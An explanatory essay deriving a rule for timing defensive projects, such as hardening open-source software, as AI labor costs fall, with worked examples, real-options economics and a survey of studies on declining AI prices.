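# When to start a defensive AI project while AI labor gets cheaper

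## What is being decided, and why is it hard?

A defensive project is work meant to reduce the harm from a particular threat, and it helps only once people finish it and put it to use. Examples include repairing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can assemble a dangerous virus, and building tools that catch misbehavior in AI systems. Much of this work consists of reading, writing and checking code or text, which AI systems now do at a price that has been falling quickly.

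A team planning a defensive AI project has to choose when to start. If it starts today, it pays today's price for AI labor and gets the protection early. If it waits, the same work costs less and stronger AI may finish it faster, but the threat may arrive in the meantime.

### Four terms

AI labor is work that AI systems do in place of paid people. Teams buy it as computing time, usually at a price per million tokens (word fragments). In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A code review that reads 2 million tokens and writes 400,000 costs $100 at that price, and would cost $10 if the price fell tenfold.

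The hazard rate (λ) is the yearly rate at which the threat arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1, the threat has about a 9.5% chance of arriving within one year and about a 39% chance within five.

Discounting means giving later costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate (r) of 0.05 a year, $1 million one year from now counts as about $951,000 today. The discount rate excludes the threat itself because the hazard rate already covers it.

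Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, uses it in *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal for securing open-source software. IFP assumes that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $4.8 million per incident. An unrepaired vulnerability therefore has an expected cost of $24,000, eight times the $3,000 that IFP allows for fixing it.

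### An illustrative example

Suppose a team wants to harden widely used open-source software (code that anyone may read, use and change) by finding and removing flaws that attackers could use. The numbers in this example are invented. If the team starts now, the project costs $10 million and takes six months. The threat is a wave of attacks on that code, with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and the finished project would avert $200 million in losses (for instance, by halving a $400 million loss). The discount rate is 0.05, and the project's cost falls tenfold a year.

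Waiting a full year would cut the project's cost from $10 million to $1 million. Over that year the threat has a 9.5% chance of arriving, so the delay adds about $19 million in expected losses, before adjusting for discounting or build time. A full year therefore looks too long to wait, but a shorter delay might not be, because more of the saving comes early while the risk builds up almost evenly. In the first month the cost drops by about $1.7 million and expected losses rise by about the same amount, so even this simple case needs a start rule, the condition under which starting now beats waiting a little longer.

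IFP has proposed a real project similar to the example, which would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust, a programming language that prevents a large class of memory errors. IFP estimates that the project would cost $100 million over five years and save about $2 billion, the same 20 to 1 ratio as in the example. But it expects about 70% of the money to go to expert staff, whose pay does not fall with the price of computing, while the project in the example, as first set up, uses only AI labor.

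### A late defense

If a threat does most of its damage at once, a defense finished after the attack prevents little of the harm, and the money spent on it is largely wasted. Delay does less harm with an ordinary purchase such as a computer, where a firm that buys a year late loses only a year's use. Many attacks recur, however, and a late defense still helps against the next one.

The margin can be a matter of days. Adam and Volz (2026) report in *What is PHP?* that in October 2026 researchers at Calif, a small US security company, used an OpenAI model to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Details leaked to a hacker forum, and the foundation that oversees PHP released its fix a day early. Governments and companies took websites offline on 21 October, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). By the next afternoon, the risk-intelligence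 company Dataminr had seen scanning and non-working exploits, but no confirmed break-in.

After a fix is released, every organization that runs the software must also install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) summarizes a report by IBM and Red Hat that cites two studies of the delays. In one, serious flaws in applications took an average of about 55 days to fix. In the other, half of the flaws in third-party components remained open after 358 days. The build time in the illustrative example therefore has to run until the protection is in use.

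### Cheaper defense and cheaper attack

Mythos Preview's security skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from training specifically for security work. Anthropic reports that these improvements made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. If a team waits for a stronger model to harden its systems, attackers may get that model too.

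In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic warned that defending the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months. Anthropic sells the models it recommends to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in urging them to act quickly. But the rise in discovered vulnerabilities also supports acting quickly. According to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026), the number of software vulnerabilities found in 2026 is on track to roughly double the 2025 record.

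Faster AI progress lowers the future cost of the project, which favors waiting, but it may also bring the threat closer, which favors starting. Knowing that AI is moving fast is therefore not enough to choose a start date. The illustrative example holds the hazard rate at 0.1 while costs fall tenfold a year, which is probably its least realistic assumption.

AI developers face a version of the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees the need for defenses against other AI as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

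### The case for speeding up, and for waiting

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes both cases in one essay, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The essay mainly proposes speeding up AI applications that protect humanity from catastrophe, such as forecasting tools, systems for negotiating and verifying agreements, automated safety research, and pathogen screening.

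General AI progress makes such tools possible, but when people start using them also depends on training data, the software built around the model, who gets computing time, and whether institutions are ready to adopt them. People can work on all of these in advance, usually without anyone else's consent. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. It thinks a gain of a few weeks or months is realistic for commercially attractive tools, and many months or even years for neglected ones.

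Small speed-ups could still matter a great deal, because capabilities may change greatly within a few months during rapid progress. A modest speed-up could put a protective capability in place before the dangerous one it is meant to counter, instead of after it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely that is, which Forethought does not estimate. In the illustrative example, finishing after three months instead of six changes the outcome only if the threat arrives between months three and six. The chance of that is about 2.4%, so the speed-up is worth about $4.8 million before discounting. With a hazard rate of 1 a year, it would be worth about $34 million.

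Forethought also expects AI to make some current work obsolete soon. If people can realistically wait and have that work done cheaply later, they can do something else in the meantime. This doesn't conflict with the first argument, because the two apply to different pieces of work, and sometimes to different parts of one project. IFP wants to start its rewriting program at once, but advises against spending heavily on elaborate software to help current AI with difficult translations, because IFP expects general progress to solve part of that problem anyway.

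*Which questions can't we punt?*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI strategy research, goes further in arguing for waiting. It recommends postponing questions about the later stages of AI development unless there is an active reason to answer them now, because AI may eventually multiply research capacity a hundredfold. Research done today would then add little unless it was useful before that increase.

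One commenter replied that a 50% chance of later AI work swamping today's cuts the expected value of today's work by about half, and a 90% chance cuts it to about a tenth. Since some projects are many times as valuable as others, a reduction of that size should often shift priorities without ruling a topic out. The two sides still disagreed about how often anyone can be more than 90% sure of this. Those defending the essay thought it possible for some topics. The commenter doubted it, because outsiders may lack access to the best tools, the answer may be needed early, and AI may improve at engineering well before it improves at conceptual work.

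Another commenter pointed out that strategy research is almost purely mental work. Biological monitoring and defenses need other inputs, some with delays that no amount of AI labor removes, so postponing them is riskier than postponing strategy research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns about leaving problems to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), because some of those problems will arrive before it does.

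### What others would build anyway

A defensive project deserves credit only for protection that would not otherwise exist. Some of that protection might have come anyway, which is the main objection to speeding up such projects in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. A donor's money may displace investment that a company would have made. Once costs fall, other people may find today's work trivial to repeat.

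Falling costs can therefore weaken the case for starting now by making a later start cheaper and by making it more likely that somebody else will do the job. The illustrative example assumes that nobody else would, which gives starting today an expected benefit of about $124 million, discounted and summed over every later date on which the threat might arrive. If another group were certain to put the same protection in place 18 months from now, the project would provide only one extra year of protection, and the benefit would drop to about $17 million. That is still more than the $10 million cost, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 12.

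Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead can be vital if it comes at the right moment. It also suggests choosing work that markets reward poorly or that will be slow to automate.

Open-source security is a hard test of this advice because so many organizations have moved into it. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) counts at least five industry initiatives announced within two months, plus a US government program, Gold Eagle. The largest sum is the $5 billion behind Project Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat run with 20,000 engineers, according to *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (Tech Newsday, 2026). Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in usage credits. A budget of $10 million is small compared with these sums. *Introducing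 Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that in the first week of a program with OpenAI, the security firm's staff found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects.

Important code can still lack a maintainer despite large announcements. Quintin (2026) points out in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP still depends on a few volunteers. Companies that rely on shared code benefit from a repair whoever pays for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Brundage, in *Operation Patchlight*, likewise considers open-source security too poorly rewarded.

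The shortage is mostly in checking and repair. Anthropic estimated in its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers would eventually fix more, but some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Finding flaws, by contrast, already involves much duplication. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May 2026 that researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same vulnerabilities, and a second team found the PHP flaws independently of Calif.

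A new team would probably add more by repairing code than by searching it. Repair also still takes the most human time, so the example's tenfold yearly fall in cost is least likely to hold for it.

### The inputs

Seven quantities describe the choice. The last column separates what a team can measure from what it has to judge.

| Input | Illustrative value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost today (C) | $10 million | Budgets and quotes, with judgment about scope |
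| Rate of cost decline (g) | 2.3 a year, a tenfold fall | Measured past prices; judgment about future ones |
| AI share of the cost (a) | 1, the whole cost | Budget breakdown; judgment about which human tasks AI can take over |
| Build time (D) | 0.5 years | Records of similar projects; judgment about new methods |
| Hazard rate (λ) | 0.1 a year | Judgment |
| Discount rate (r) | 0.05 a year | A choice, with interest rates as a guide |
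| Averted loss (qL) | $200 million | Judgment about the loss (L), the fraction prevented (q) and what others would do |

Even the cost can be very uncertain when nobody has settled the scope of the work. *Patching all security relevant open source software*, a rough estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum for a far larger job than the illustrative one, has a middle value of $1.9 billion and a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. A team with a defined list of software libraries can estimate its cost much more precisely, but it can't narrow the hazard rate in the same way, because a new kind of threat has no past arrivals to count. The saving from a delay is therefore usually easier to estimate than the risk, and people who set a budget using only the firmer number will lean toward waiting.

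## When should a single project start?

The best time to start a project is when the saving from waiting another week has fallen to the expected loss from another week without protection. In the illustrative example, delaying the start by a week saves about $470,000, mostly because AI labor gets cheaper, and adds about $360,000 in expected losses. The team therefore gains by waiting at first, but the weekly saving shrinks over time.

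No published model appears to combine all seven inputs. The start rule below is derived from standard methods for timing investments, not from empirical evidence about defensive projects.

### The value of a start date

Suppose the team starts s years from today. The defense then comes into use at time s + D. It averts a loss of qL if the threat arrives after that, and nothing if the threat arrives earlier.

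Let S(t) be the probability that the threat has not arrived by time t. At a constant hazard rate, S(t) = exp(−λt). The chance that the threat arrives in a very short interval dt around time t is λ(t)·S(t)·dt. The expected benefit from that interval is this chance multiplied by qL and by the discount factor exp(−rt). The total expected benefit is the sum over all intervals after completion.

The team pays C(s) when it starts, and discounting reduces that cost by exp(−rs). It pays only if the threat has not yet come, which has probability S(s), because a threat that strikes only once leaves nothing to defend against afterwards. The value of planning to start at time s is therefore:

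V(s) = qL · ∫ λ(t) · S(t) · exp(−rt) dt − C(s) · S(s) · exp(−rs)

The integral runs from t = s + D to infinity. C(s) is the cost of the whole project as the team would budget for it on the start date. If the team buys computing time throughout the build and later purchases are cheaper, C(s) should include that saving.

### One more week of waiting

Starting a week later delays completion by a week. The team loses the first week of protection, and after that the defense works as it would have with the earlier start. The loss from a short delay therefore depends on the hazard rate around the completion date, and hardly at all on the risk in later years.

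Differentiating V(s) and removing the factors common to both sides gives the start rule in its general form. The team should keep waiting while

C(s) · (g + r + λ(s)) > qL · λ(s + D) · exp(−rD) · S(s + D)/S(s)

The left side is the yearly rate at which waiting saves money, about $24.5 million a year in the example. The falling price of AI labor saves $23 million a year at today's cost, and keeping the money for longer is worth another $0.5 million. The remaining $1 million comes from the chance that the threat arrives first and the team never spends its budget. This counts as a saving because the value of starting includes the cost only if the team pays it.

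The right side is the value of the protection lost per year of waiting. A hazard rate of 0.1 and an averted loss of $200 million give $20 million a year. Discounting takes off about 2.5%, because the benefit comes half a year after the spending. Another 4.9% comes off for the chance that the threat arrives during the build, when the money is spent but the defense is not yet in use. That leaves about $18.6 million a year, which is less than the $24.5 million on the left, so the team should wait.

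The rule uses the hazard rate on two dates, when the project starts and when it is completed. This makes no difference if the rate is constant, but if it is rising and the project takes long to build, waiting does more harm than you would estimate from today's rate.

### The rule for a constant hazard rate

With a constant hazard rate, the integral has a simple solution. Let B be the expected benefit of the project on the day it starts, provided that the threat has not come by then:

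B = qL · λ/(λ + r) · exp(−(λ + r)D)

The fraction λ/(λ + r) accounts for how far in the future the threat may be. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, the threat arrives in ten years on average, so a 5% discount rate reduces the $200 million averted loss to about $133 million. The six-month build lowers that to about $124 million.

The value of starting at time s is then exp(−(λ + r)s) · (B − C·exp(−gs)), with C as the cost today. The team should start now if

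B/C ≥ 1 + g/(λ + r)

Otherwise it should wait for

ln[(C/B) · (1 + g/(λ + r))]/g years

In the example, the ratio of benefit to cost (B/C) is 12.4, below the threshold of 1 + 2.303/0.15, or 16.4. The best wait is 0.12 years, about six weeks. By then the project costs $7.6 million and B/C has risen to the threshold.

A short wait is better even though the project's benefits are twelve times its costs. Checking whether benefits exceed costs, a common test in cost-benefit analysis, compares starting today with never starting, but the team's actual alternative is to start next month at a lower price.

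The table gives the result for several start dates. The last column is the expected benefit minus the expected cost, in today's money.

| Start | Cost at the start | Chance that the threat arrives before completion | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10.0 million | 4.9% | $113.7 million |
| In six weeks (the best date) | $7.6 million | 6.0% | $114.0 million |
| In three months | $5.6 million | 7.2% | $113.7 million |
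| In six months | $3.2 million | 9.5% | $111.8 million |
| In one year | $1.0 million | 13.9% | $105.6 million |
| In two years | $0.1 million | 22.1% | $91.6 million |

Starting on the best date is worth only about $340,000 more than starting today, or 0.3% of the project's net value. Starting in three months is worth about the same as starting today, so a team that spends three months working out the best date has used up the gain. Waiting a year costs about $8 million. In this example, a team that is unsure of its inputs would lose less by starting too early than by starting too late.

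McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, found a similar tolerance for timing errors in ordinary investments. He compared simple rules, such as investing only when the expected return reaches 20%, with optimal timing. The simple rules generally captured at least half of the value of being able to choose the date, and often as much as 90%. But in his tests, waiting too long usually lost less value than investing too soon. His test projects had benefits that just covered their costs, so investing at once gave up everything that waiting could have gained. In the illustrative example, the benefits are twelve times the cost, so starting immediately secures nearly all of the value.

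### Why a faster price fall can shorten the wait

When costs fall faster, the threshold rises, because a team that will soon be able to buy the same work for much less should wait for the lower price. But costs also reach any given level sooner. Rearranged, the rule is to start when the project's cost has fallen to a target of B/(1 + g/(λ + r)), which is $7.6 million in the example. If costs fell a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, the target would drop to $3.9 million, but the cost would also fall twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the wait would grow from about six weeks to less than eleven.

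At still faster rates the wait gets shorter again. The threshold grows roughly in proportion to g, but the wait depends on the threshold's logarithm divided by g, and the logarithm grows much more slowly than g. In the example, with the other inputs unchanged, the team should start at once if costs fall less than about 5.5-fold a year. Above that rate the best wait lengthens to a maximum of about 75 days, when costs fall roughly a hundredfold a year, and then shortens.

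For an expensive project, a faster fall in costs shortens the best wait even at moderate rates. Suppose the same protection cost $100 million today instead of $10 million. The best wait would be about 21 months if costs fell threefold a year, 13 months if they fell tenfold, and 8 months if they fell a hundredfold. The wait shortens because the team needs a large fall in costs before starting, and faster progress brings it sooner.

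Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds the same pattern when he studies when to launch superintelligence, where waiting reduces the risk that the launch causes a catastrophe rather than the cost of a defense. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where a patient who waits may get a more skilled surgeon but may also die before the operation. People alive today face a similar trade-off in his model, because they continue to die of ordinary causes while safety research goes on. He finds that the longest delays are best when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Very fast progress favors an earlier launch because the risk soon becomes acceptable, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little.

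### Earlier models with a falling cost

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms deciding when to buy new technology. Hoppe (2002) surveys this work in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*. Reinganum's 1981 model is the closest in form to the start rule. In it, two competing firms can adopt a technology that lowers their production costs, and the price of adopting it falls over time on a schedule both firms know.

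The first firm to adopt a technology chooses its date by weighing the extra profit it loses with each year of delay against what it saves, which is the interest on the adoption cost plus the fall in that cost. If the cost falls at a steady rate g and the interest rate is r, the best date is when the extra yearly profit equals the cost times (g + r). The start rule replaces extra profit with expected averted loss, adds λ to the left side because the threat may come first, and adjusts for the build time.

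Competition affects the two problems differently. A firm in Reinganum's model profits from adopting before its rival. Hoppe reports that Fudenberg and Tirole later showed that firms able to react to each other will race to adopt first, until being first brings no advantage. A team that repairs shared software has less reason to race, because potential funders may each prefer to let someone else go first. The start rule leaves out both racing and waiting for others, except that it counts only protection nobody else would have provided.

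### Waiting for information

Falling costs are one reason to delay an investment that is already worth making. Another is that the investor may learn something before committing money it cannot recover. Pindyck (1990) illustrates the second reason in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* with an imaginary factory that costs $800 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $100 now. Next year its price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected net value of $300.

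If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the net value is $386 in today's money. The extra $86 comes only from not building the factory in the bad case, since the factory gets no cheaper and the expected price of the item does not rise. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build it at once, because the revenue lost during the year would outweigh the value of learning whether the price rises.

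Pindyck's example depends on two conditions: the firm cannot recover its money after building, and it can still build later. A defensive project meets the first condition, since nobody can resell a finished code review. It meets the second only until the threat arrives. Pindyck notes that waiting for information is worth less when delay costs more.

Economists call the study of such choices real options, because the right to invest later resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. Hoppe cites McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) and a 1994 book by Dixit and Pindyck as examples of this literature. McDonald and Siegel's best-known result is that, for reasonable values of the inputs, an investor may do best to wait until benefits are twice the cost.

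### The start rule as a special case

The working-paper version, McDonald and Siegel (1982), contains the full derivation. In the model, an investor can pay a cost at any time to receive a benefit. Both amounts may drift up or down at a steady average rate, with random percentage changes around it. The investor should act when the ratio of benefit to cost reaches a threshold.

McDonald and Siegel also consider a benefit that can suddenly drop to zero. For example, a competitor may release a better product while a company delays its own. If such an event has a constant yearly rate λ, the investor adds λ to the discount rate and otherwise uses the same formula. In the start rule, this event is the arrival of the threat, which makes the project worthless. McDonald and Siegel work out this case for a fixed cost, but adding λ also works for a falling cost, because λ affects only how long the opportunity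 will last.

For a benefit that stays constant until the threat arrives and a cost that falls at an average rate g, their threshold becomes ε/(ε − 1). The number ε is the solution greater than 1 of this equation:

λ + r = g · (ε − 1) + ½ · σ² · ε · (ε − 1)

Here σ is the yearly volatility, or how widely the ratio of benefit to cost varies around its trend. Without random variation, σ is zero and ε equals 1 + (λ + r)/g. The threshold is then 1 + g/(λ + r), the same as in the start rule.

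When the cost is falling, waiting has value even if the investor knows the future exactly. McDonald and Siegel write that comparing benefits with costs is sufficient when future benefits involve no randomness, but that statement applies to a fixed cost.

Random changes in cost raise the threshold because the team can benefit from an unexpectedly large fall and does not have to start after a rise. The effect is small in the illustrative example because the steady tenfold fall in cost already gives the team a strong reason to wait. A volatility of 50% a year raises the threshold from 16.4 to about 17.2, so the team would wait until the project cost $7.2 million instead of $7.6 million. A volatility of 100% raises it to about 19.9. If the cost had no downward trend, 50% volatility would raise the threshold from 1 to 2.4.

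In McDonald and Siegel's model of ordinary investments, a higher chance of sudden loss only makes the opportunity less valuable. But a defensive project would be worthless without a threat, so a higher hazard rate λ can increase B as well as lower the threshold.

Teams may also be unsure whether a defense will work at all. Hoppe describes a 1982 model by Jensen in which a firm watches for signs that a technology is profitable and adopts it once it is confident enough. In a later model by McCardle, the firm pays for information and stops gathering it once its estimate is high enough to adopt the technology or low enough to reject it. A defensive team could get that kind of information from a small trial on a few software libraries. The cost of a trial is easier to justify when the fraction q is in serious doubt than when only the price of computing is uncertain.

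### A price that falls in steps

The start rule assumes that costs fall smoothly and that the team knows what they will be. If costs fall in steps, for instance when a developer releases a new model, looking only one week ahead can give the wrong answer. Suppose the example project will cost $10 million until a release halves that cost. Before the release, a week's delay saves only about $29,000 and loses about $360,000 of protection, so the weekly comparison favors starting. But if the release is two weeks away, the team would save $5 million by waiting. Comparing the full value of each start date shows that waiting is better if the release is less than about 15 weeks away.

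Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, analyze a firm that expects several improvements but does not know when they will come. The firm should buy the best technology available once its equipment has fallen far enough behind. It also revises its expectations as time passes without an improvement, so a technology it once declined can later become worth buying. A team that has postponed its project for a new model should likewise reconsider if the model does not appear, because extending the wait each time the release slips would prolong the delay without bringing the saving.

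When the size of the next improvement is also uncertain, the case for waiting is stronger. In *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) find that a firm that can adopt only once should do so more slowly than a simple comparison of benefits and costs implies. A team that buys computing time is less committed than such a firm, because it can change models partway through the work. For a firm that can switch several times, Farzin and colleagues conclude that the simple comparison is right for every switch except the last. But Hoppe reports that Doraszelski later found a higher threshold even for firms that can switch a limited number of times, so being able to switch does not remove the reason to wait.

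### One threat and one start date

The rule also assumes a single threat that strikes once. If attacks in the example instead recur indefinitely at the same average rate, and the defense averts $200 million each time, the expected benefit rises from $124 million to about $390 million. But the best wait shortens only from about six weeks to about four, because a week's delay still loses one week of protection, and that week is worth nearly the same as before.

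Two other simplifications matter more. The rule assumes that the build time is fixed and that the hazard rate doesn't depend on AI prices. It also counts only expected losses, so a team that especially wants to avoid a very large loss should start earlier than the rule indicates.

The assumption of a single start date is easier to drop, because most projects have parts that differ in value. Suppose half of the $10 million budget would secure the most widely used libraries and provide 80% of the protection. That half has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 19.8, above the threshold of 16.4, so the team should start it today. The other half has a ratio of 4.9 and should wait about six months. The two parts together are worth about $115.4 million, compared with $114.0 million for the whole project started on its best single date. Splitting the work therefore gains about four times as much as timing the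 undivided project perfectly.

Splitting the project also lets the team stop between parts if its expectations change. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1987) find that when a project takes time to build, even moderate uncertainty about its finished value can make a simple comparison of benefits and costs lead to far too much investment. A software team can limit that risk by making each part useful on its own, so that stopping early still leaves some code secure.

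## How fast is AI work getting cheaper?

Published estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices run from 7% to 900-fold. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measured. Some tracked the price of a token, while others tracked the cost of a whole task. Some used the cheapest model that could do the job, while others averaged over every model on sale. The relevant figure for timing a defensive project is the yearly fall in the cost of doing the same work to the same standard.

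If the cost falls by a factor of F each year, the rate of cost decline g is ln F. The tenfold fall in the illustrative example gives g = 2.3, a threefold fall gives 1.1, and a 40% fall gives about 0.5.

### Tokens at a fixed test score

The fastest reported declines are in the price per token. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, measured them in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). They chose scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and tracked the lowest price per token at which any model could match each score.

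In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. On this benchmark, the trend line through the prices of the cheapest models falls 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and score levels Epoch AI examined, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would persist.

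The cost of an answer depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, so they can cost more per answer than older models even when their price per token is lower.

### The cost of a finished test

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, which gives the cost of the whole run. It then estimates how that cost changed between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with the same score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

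The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The estimate was 5.3-fold for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold for a set of competition mathematics problems, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9.

The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is closest to a defensive project because models must fix real faults in open-source software. Its cost fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but the estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval runs from a rise of almost 50% a year to a 32-fold fall. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of work the illustrative team would buy.

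A newer Epoch AI report, Emberson and Roodman's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), also counts the tokens used. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, with data from 2023 on. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per science question in early 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

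Costs fell faster for newer capabilities. On average, the cost of reaching a score fell 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, and 32% a quarter two years later. If they lasted a year, those rates would cut the cost 75-fold (g = 4.3) and 4.7-fold (g = 1.5). A team that needs a capability only the newest models have would therefore save much more by waiting a short time than a team whose work a two-year-old model can do. One possible reason, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to offer a capability can charge more until competitors catch up.

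The 13-fold figure is a high estimate for an actual project because it assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and few buyers do. Developers may also train models specifically for well-known tests, which lowers the cost of reaching a given test score more than it lowers the cost of useful work.

### The average model on sale

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. He matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores and followed prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The list price of any one model fell about 7% a year. At constant capability, the average price per token fell about 40% a year (g = 0.51, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). Other ways of handling measurement error and suspect benchmarks gave central estimates of g between 0.34 and 0.89.

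The difference between 7% and 40% comes from new models, which offered more capability at a similar price. A team that never changes models therefore misses most of the saving. Half of the index's fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu's rate is lower partly because he averaged over all models on sale, including expensive ones that a careful buyer would avoid. Averaging can't explain the whole difference, because even the lowest price fell only 0.46 a year in logs among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 0.84 among those above the 75th percentile. Zhu also used a different period and different capability levels from the Epoch AI studies. The choice of models matters too. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, he found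 a fall of 1.94 a year, or 3.07 when he gave more weight to the models people used most.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked token prices by market tier rather than by capability. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. The mid-tier rate fits a team that always buys the current mid-tier model. But models in each tier also improve each year, so both rates understate how fast the cost of the same work falls.

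| Study | What stayed fixed | Period | Yearly fall | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Benchmark score, priced per token | Up to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 2.2 to 6.8 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Benchmark score, with tokens counted | From 2023 | 13-fold | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, with tokens counted | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 |
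| Zhu | Estimated capability, priced per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4- to 2.4-fold | 0.34 to 0.89 |
| Du | Market tier, priced per token | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | 0.45 to 0.63 |

The best-supported range for g is 1.6 to 2.6 for a team that can test its results and will switch whenever a cheaper model passes. A team tied to one supplier, or to a short list of approved models, should plan on a value closer to 0.5. The illustrative value of 2.3 is therefore on the optimistic side, and applies only to the AI part of the budget.

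### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues attributed part of the fall in cost to cheaper hardware, part to competition, and the rest to better algorithms. They took the price of hardware at constant performance to fall 30% a year. They measured the effect of competition by dividing the rate of progress for closed-weight models, which their developers keep private, by the rate for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its sellers have little room for a profit margin. For GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight models alone. Removing the fall in hardware prices from the open-weight figure leaves a factor of about 3.2 a year for algorithms.

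Competition is the least dependable of the three, because sellers can cut a profit margin only until it is gone. A cautious team could therefore use the open-weight rate, which gives g = 1.5.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why raw token prices can fall much faster than threefold. Hardware and pricing contribute, but developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. They may train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or train it for longer than its size would normally justify. The paper cites an estimate that training with 10 to 100 times as much computing cuts the computing needed to run the model about tenfold.

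Developers have good reason to spend that money on capabilities that millions of customers want, so a rare skill, such as finding a particular class of memory error, may get cheaper more slowly. None of these studies priced security work separately, though.

### Failed attempts and checking

A team using AI to repair software has to pay to check each attempt, whereas a benchmark has an answer key that makes checking free. Let x be the cost of one AI attempt, k the cost of checking it, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the check catches every failure and each new attempt has the same chance of success, an accepted repair costs (x + k)/p on average.

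Suppose an AI attempt at a repair costs $3, an expert's check costs $7, and half of the attempts succeed. Each accepted repair then costs $20 on average. If the price of AI labor fell tenfold, that cost would fall to $14.60, a saving of 27%. If every attempt succeeded at the old price, it would fall to $10. Better reliability saves more in this invented example because each failed attempt also requires a check. In practice, a model that fails a hard repair once is likely to fail it again, so hard repairs can cost more than this calculation implies.

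*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports success rates for repairs to open-source Python libraries. In one task, a model given only the original text of a bug report solved the problem in 47% of runs with low reasoning effort and 99% with high effort. Low effort therefore needed about 2.1 attempts per success. High effort would be cheaper if a run cost less than 2.1 times as much, or even somewhat more, because the team would have fewer attempts to check. More structured descriptions of the fault also helped. With ten of these, the success rate was 99.6%.

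The same paper shows why an average token price is a poor guide to the cost of such work. At low effort, about 90% of the tokens were earlier text that the model reread at a discount. The text it wrote made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the spending, at Kimi K3's list prices. A price cut for reading would therefore apply to less than half of the spending.

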